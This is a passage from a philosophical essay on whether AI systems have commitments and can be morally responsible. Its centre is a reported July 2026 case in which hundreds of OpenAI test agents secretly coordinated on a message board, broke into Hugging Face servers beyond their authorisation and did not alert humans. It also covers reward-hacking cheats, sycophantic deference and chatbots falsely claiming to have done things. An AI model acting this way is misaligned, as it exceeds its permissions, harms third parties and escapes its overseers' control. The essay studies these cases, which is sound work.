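He claims that having this capacity towards a goal is both necessary and sufficient for being committed to it, and that the capacity's limits show how strong the commitment is. Suppose one vegan eats meat when there is nothing else to eat or when refusing would be rude, and another eats it only when there is nothing else. The second is more strongly committed, because she gives way in only some of the conditions in which the first does. If one gave way only when there was nothing else and the other only when refusing would be rude, the definition wouldn't rank them.

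Fleig-Goldstein's example for language models is an addition problem. GPT-3 answered that 3 + 3 is 6, but if the user wrote that it was 7, the model might apologise and agree. The goal is correct arithmetic, and the experimenter changes the constraints by adding a false correction to the text. Deferring to the user serves that goal when the user is right, but GPT-3 also deferred when the user was wrong. GPT-4 received the same correction and kept its answer. Fleig-Goldstein concludes that GPT-4 has a genuine but bounded commitment to norms of rationality.

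We could test the model that advised Ben in the same way. A user might plead with it, flatter it, or claim that everybody breaks promises like this one. If the model kept to its advice under this pressure, but changed it on learning that Nora had released Ben from his promise, Fleig-Goldstein would credit it with some commitment to the norm of keeping promises. Keshet would say we still hadn't shown that the promise meant anything to the model.

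The main objection to the account is that it attributes commitments to too many things. A stream that meets a rock takes another path downhill, and Fleig-Goldstein accepts that one might call this a very weak commitment. He says the same of an imaginary toaster that fetches its own bread and orders more when the box is empty. He argues that neither is responsible for anything, because responsibility requires sufficiently strong commitments to the relevant norms.

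This protects the toaster from blame, but it doesn't show that the toaster has commitments. Fleig-Goldstein quotes Akeel Bilgrami, who holds that a committed person must be prepared to criticise herself, or accept criticism, when she falls short. A chess program that switches to a quicker method when its clock runs low may keep playing as well as it can without being prepared to do either. In reply to a similar objection about apologies, Fleig-Goldstein says a system needs meta-reflection to recognise its errors as errors. That supports the claim that meta-reflection is necessary for commitment, but the chess program suggests it isn't sufficient.

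### Holding others to account

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, thinks it is a mistake to look for commitments in a system's workings or behaviour. He follows Robert Brandom, an inferentialist philosopher who explains meaning through the giving of reasons. On Brandom's view, to assert something is to take on a commitment within a social practice. The participants keep score by tracking what each has committed herself to, asking for her reasons, and holding her to what follows from what she said.

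When a person talks with a model, Fenoglio argues, only the person keeps score. The person judges whether an output is correct, people are accountable for relying on it, and an output that nobody takes up has no standing. A more capable model would not change this, because having commitments depends on one's position in the practice, which no behaviour can establish. To hold that position, a system would have to be open to challenge and sanction, and bear the consequences when others withdrew their trust. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI system that position.

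The agents that Wei and colleagues tested can do some of the tracking. They can record what they owe to whom, and GPT-6.1 Sol often checks with Alice when a colleague reports that she has cancelled. But if the assistant forgets her room and she stops trusting it, it loses little, and a better memory wouldn't change that.

Even so, Fenoglio makes responsibility depend too heavily on what other people grant. Suppose a village refuses to accept a servant's promises or listen to her reasons. If she poisons the well, knowing why it is wrong, she is still to blame. The villagers are mistaken about her because she has the abilities they deny. We would likewise need to know a model's abilities before we could say that people were right to leave it out of the scorekeeping.

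The forum post *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* argues that because models can now give reasons, the ability to do so no longer shows that there is someone to answer for them. Before language models, people could hold to account anything that could speak and reason, so nobody had to check whether something could do both without being accountable. The post adds that phrases like "the model wants" may predict behaviour well but lead us to assume that there is someone who wants.

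One commenter replied that models plainly can't be responsible, because they can't make amends, suffer penalties or be compelled to do anything, and don't continue to exist as one coherent thing. The first three reasons prove little. A driver who dies in a crash he caused can't make amends or suffer a penalty, but he was still to blame, and an agent that forgot to book Alice's room can make amends by finding her another. The lack of continuing existence is a harder problem, because what made the promise might be the weights, the conversation, or the agent together with its notes, and Alice can't hold it to anything until she knows which.

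### Abilities without commitments, and commitments without abilities

Suppose an agent can recognise moral reasons and act on them across a wide range of situations, but can't commit itself to anything. It breaks its promise to Alice when it could easily have kept it. A capacity theorist would blame the agent if it had a fair opportunity to keep the promise, but Keshet would exempt it. Fleig-Goldstein would doubt that such an agent is possible, because one that kept responding to moral reasons under all sorts of pressure would already meet his test for commitment.

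For promises, the two abilities are hard to separate. The reason to book the room is "I promised Alice", and an agent can't recognise that reason without recognising the promise as its own. A capacity theorist therefore also needs some self-attribution, but she doesn't need the agent to endorse what it does or care about having promised. Here her view seems better than Keshet's. If Ben understood why Nora was relying on him and could have gone to work, the fact that he had never regarded a promise as binding would not excuse him. Keshet might answer that Ben could have committed himself, which is all Keshet's premises require. That answer is reasonable, but it makes responsibility depend on an unused ability, as capacity accounts do.

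Someone can have commitments but impaired abilities. Ruth has promised to phone her brother every Sunday. She means it, writes herself reminders, and is ashamed when she misses a call, but a stroke has damaged her memory and she forgets most weeks. A capacity theorist wouldn't blame her. Keshet doesn't have to either, because he claims only that commitment is necessary for responsibility. But Ruth's commitment can't explain why she isn't to blame, so he would have to appeal to what she is able to do.

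Fleig-Goldstein can explain it. He sorts failures by the constraint that caused them and asks mainly whether the agent could reasonably have improved it. Ruth can't repair her memory, so her failure is excusable. A driver who misses a speed sign because he is upset about work deserves a ticket, since he can learn to manage his feelings. But Fleig-Goldstein adds that anyone can be excused for sometimes forgetting, because nobody can have a perfect memory. That would seem to excuse the rested surgeon, whom Rudy-Hiller blames. Rudy-Hiller asks whether the surgeon could have remembered the chart that day, not whether she could have improved her memory.

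Chatbots also make promises they cannot keep. A chatbot that writes "I'll remind you tomorrow" may have no way of running again until the user returns. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 293 requests for things like a reminder or a call back. When the models had no tools and no information about how they ran, four small open models promised something impossible, or claimed to have already done it, in 45.9 per cent of replies, compared with 4.4 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol.

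On a capacity account, nobody should blame such a chatbot for failing to send the reminder, but we can still ask whether it could have known not to promise one. When Tang and colleagues told the small models that they ran only when the user wrote and couldn't contact anyone, the failures fell by nearly half. Even a chatbot with all the relevant moral abilities would have some excuse for the promise if nobody had told it this. The operator, who knew how the chatbot ran and could have explained it in four sentences, would be easier to blame.

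## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face: many agents and their maker

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to. Most of the agents were copies of one model. At least a few agents refused to take part, which may be evidence about whether the others could have refused too.

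In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must attack a piece of software using only one particular weakness and retrieve a code called a flag as proof. Some of the tasks may have no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but some agents stuck on hard tasks found a way to leave messages for one another.

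METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. The investigators had the agents' written reasoning but used AI to analyse most of it, so the finer figures are approximate. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

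### What the agents thought was allowed

METR had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. Ninety-seven wanted to learn about or get access to the program that would score them, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Twenty-one wanted to help other agents. By then the agents knew how to work out the flags without doing the tasks, but they believed the scorer would reject a flag obtained that way. The scorer never checked how a flag was obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

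Many of the agents recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. METR found three to six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, but none that did.

OpenAI describes an agent that stopped because it had no permission to harm real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. But only Hugging Face could authorise access to its systems. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol made a similar mistake about who had the authority to cancel Alice's booking.

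The agents therefore did fairly well at noticing a reason to stop, but it is less clear that they saw it as a moral reason. An agent that writes "out of scope" may be thinking only of the rules of the test, though some agents also asked whether the attack was ethical.

### The agents that did not join

About 500 of the agents on the board never joined the attack, but this doesn't mean they all declined. METR doesn't break this group down, but it reports that 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and that over 90 per cent of them joined. At most 53 of those agents stayed out, so roughly 450 of the 500 must have come from outside that group. Some of these may have found the board too late, but most had probably finished running before the attack began.

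Some of the 53 may have run out of time or been busy with something else, rather than refusing. METR describes one agent that recognised the attack as malicious and kept out of it. OpenAI says that some agents "walked away", and quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and another that called it "clearly infrastructure hacking".

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5 per cent ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Among the agents that METR traced to the board, 1,074 ran the internal model and 122 ran Sol. If 5 per cent of the 700 attackers ran Sol, then 35 of the Sol agents on the board (29 per cent) took part in the attack, compared with 62 per cent of those running the internal model.

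This comparison is rough. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, gives the 5 per cent as a share of activity, and the Sol agents may have had less time. But the comparison raises the possibility that the agents that refused were running Sol. Neither METR nor OpenAI says which model those agents were running. If it was Sol, we can learn little about the internal model from their refusals.

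### What a copy's refusal would show

If some of the agents that refused did run the internal model, we have actual cases in which an agent with the same weights declined in nearly the same situation. This is more direct evidence of what the other agents could have done than we ever have about a person. To decide whether the surgeon could have remembered the chart, for example, we have to imagine her on similar occasions.

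A handful of refusals among hundreds of copies could still be flukes, like the answer that came to Fluky John, because one randomly drawn word early on can redirect a long chain of reasoning. The refusals look less like flukes if the agents refused for the reason they gave, that the attack was wrong. But Samway and colleagues' results suggest that the reasons a model gives are not always the ones that produced its choice. It would help to know whether refusals became more common as the harm grew.

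The copies shared weights, but each had read different text. An agent that arrived on the day of the attack was in a different position from one that had spent two days reading encouragement from its peers. The first agent's refusal shows that the model has a general ability to refuse, but not that the second agent had a fair opportunity to use that ability.

The attackers' own conduct is better evidence. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent obeyed. In METR's account, the vetoing agent has the same name as the one that first opened the way into Hugging Face. Because of the ethical risk, a different attacker decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, though it kept exploring them.

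So at least some attackers could act on a moral reason when doing so did little to hinder their task. Not sending an email closed one route among many, whereas leaving Hugging Face alone might have meant giving up on the task. They resemble the version of Jones who sees nearly every reason not to steal and acts on very few. They would easily meet Fischer and Ravizza's standard of weak reactivity, but not Brink and Nelkin's standard, since fewer than one in ten of the agents with a clear opportunity to join stayed out.

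After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks systems it should leave alone. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. This suggests an ability to stay within bounds that the July tests did not bring out. However, OpenAI doesn't say which model it tested, and it had already locked away the internal model.

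An agent that stays within bounds only when reminded isn't excused when nobody reminds it. Similarly, a man who burgles every house except those with a sign forbidding burglary is clearly able to keep out of houses, so the lack of a sign doesn't excuse him.

Training might provide a better excuse. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded cheating. One agent gained access to a program it was supposed to recreate, copied it, and received a high score. Such behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model. JoJo, the dictator's son, was also taught the wrong things growing up, but he could not see what was wrong with them. Some of the agents could see what was wrong, and nothing forced them to go on. If they had the moral abilities that Wallace requires, their training might reduce the blame, but it is hard to see how it would remove it.

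### Which thing would be responsible?

If something other than a person was to blame, one candidate is the weights, which the copies had in common. But a file of weights does nothing until a program runs it, and the same file may have produced both copies that attacked and copies that refused. OpenAI (2026) deactivated and encrypted the internal model after the incident. This makes sense as a precaution, but as a punishment it would fall equally on any copies that had refused.

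A single running agent is a better candidate for responsibility. Each had its own task, reasoning and record of what it had done. After a reset wiped part of its memory, one agent found messages on the board that it did not remember sending and worked out that it had written them. In Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller's example, Marta fails to recognise herself in this way when her neighbour shouts about her.

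But running agents don't last. Early on 12 July many stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that METR's analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR could not discover why. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July. Its engineers could in principle load an agent's old record into the same weights and ask why it had attacked Hugging Face, but it isn't obvious whether the reply would come from the original agent or a new one that had read the original's record.

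List answers that the bearer of responsibility is the whole system, not one of its parts, just as we say that a person chose, not that her brain did. In the July break-in, the whole system would be the weights together with the program that ran them, the tools, and everything the agent had read and written so far. This seems right, and it explains how one copy could be to blame and another not. But it is hard to say where such a system ends, because the agents kept notes on the board and built on each other's work, and so shared part of their memory.

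Perhaps, then, the whole collective bore responsibility. List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be responsible in its own right. It must face a choice that matters morally, be able to judge what is at stake, and have the control needed to choose accordingly. These conditions are close to those of a capacity account.

The group also needs a way to form its own judgements, because its members' majority votes on related questions may contradict each other. Suppose three managers will restart a test only if it is both isolated and monitored. The first thinks it is both, the second thinks it is only isolated, and the third thinks it is only monitored. Two of the three believe it is isolated and two believe it is monitored, but two vote against restarting it. To be consistent, the group will sometimes have to adopt a view that most of its members reject.

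The agents had the beginnings of such a procedure. They assigned work and recognised vetoes, and the veto on the email worked. But one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, and some agents ignored requests to pause. The agents never seem to have considered as a group whether to attack Hugging Face. One agent reported a way in, another confirmed it, and within hours hundreds had switched to the new project. They behaved more like a crowd of looters than a company, and the members of a crowd are each responsible for their own actions.

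OpenAI is a group agent by any reasonable standard, and its case resembles the surgeon's. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to another such message board, and OpenAI reports that they saw no need to stop the test and advised accordingly. After the agents caused an outage in early July, the company made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders who handled the outage did not know how significant the message board was.

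A volitionist would look for somebody who knew that restarting was wrong and did it anyway, and might find nobody. Rudy-Hiller would ask whether OpenAI could have put together what it already knew. It seems it could have. The company was monitoring the reasoning of many other agents, though not those in this test. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, and admits that some early signals should have prompted a faster response.

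Even so, it may be hard to blame any one employee. The people who decided to resume testing may not have heard about the warning that others saw in May. List and Pettit discuss the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open. The official inquiry found carelessness throughout the company, but the courts convicted nobody. List and Pettit argue that we should hold the company itself responsible in such cases, because otherwise people could escape blame by organising themselves badly.

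### Who answers if the agents cannot?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article. He argued that the gap opens when a machine changes its own behaviour as it learns, because its makers and operators may then be unable to control or predict it.

Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers did not intend this and could not have predicted it, and its commander did not order it. Sparrow thought we can't punish the aircraft because it can't suffer. He concluded that it would be wrong to use such weapons. A capacity theorist could instead exempt the aircraft because it can't recognise moral reasons, but this would leave the same responsibility gap.

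In "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates any such gap, arguing that our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cover new technologies. A simpler reason to doubt the gap is that someone who releases a machine knowing that it is unpredictable can be to blame for taking that risk. Similarly, a man who lets a vicious dog run loose is to blame if it bites someone, even though he couldn't say beforehand whom it would bite.

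This seems to fit OpenAI. By July the company had enough evidence to see the danger, because it knew its agents would communicate without permission and get out of their enclosures, though nobody could have predicted the exact attack, which depended on unknown flaws. A real gap would require a company that had taken every reasonable precaution and received no warning.

Maximilian Kiener proposed a way of dealing with such cases in "Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?" (2022). Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had suggested that a military commander could accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Kiener rejects this and argues that people can instead take on *answerability*, a duty to answer to others for a harm. A person can do this before or after the harm by saying so, much as people give permission by consenting. This is easier to accept than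 the earlier proposal, since people often take on duties by volunteering, but nobody comes to deserve blame that way.

Taking on answerability is most useful when nobody is at fault. A careless company already owes its victims an explanation, and offering one as a favour may obscure its fault. List's proposal in "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence" (2021) depends less on companies' goodwill. He suggests that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or somebody else has agreed to be liable for them.

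### Two companies in court

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports the state's allegation that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. According to the complaint, as reported in *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026), OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had made only 27 of these incidents public. The state wants court orders, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of its unfair competition law.

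Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". If that is right, Matthias's argument would not excuse the company, because it applies only to makers who could not have foreseen what their machines would do. Boone quotes a spokesman who said that OpenAI had worked hard to understand the problem and complained that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He did not suggest that the agents were responsible instead.

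Air Canada came closer to saying that about its chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, the chatbot on the airline's website told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. Another page of the site said he couldn't, and the airline refused him the discount. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt received about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

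The tribunal held the airline liable for what its chatbot wrote. California's case is mainly about what OpenAI itself did, such as how it tested its models and what it told the public, so the state doesn't need to show that the AI agents acted on the company's behalf. Neither case requires a court to decide whether a machine can be morally responsible. California could win even if the AI agents were full moral agents, just as a school can be liable for failing to supervise teenagers who are themselves to blame.

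### Does blaming the machine let people off?

In *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), Minjoo Joo tested something close to Véliz's worry that the people behind algorithms may escape blame. Participants read about wrongs based on real events, such as software that labelled photographs in a racist way. In some experiments, Joo gave the AI details such as a name, an age and a hobby to encourage participants to think of it as having a mind. Participants blamed the AI more when they saw its mind as more human-like.

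Joo's participants gave the company a smaller share of the blame when they had to divide it among the parties, but they blamed the company as much as before when they rated each party separately.

The second way of asking makes more sense for moral blame, which is not a fixed quantity. Two people who plan a burglary together are not each half to blame. But courts often have to divide a fixed sum of damages. Where each party pays only its own share, the victim would never receive any share that a court assigned to an AI system with no money.
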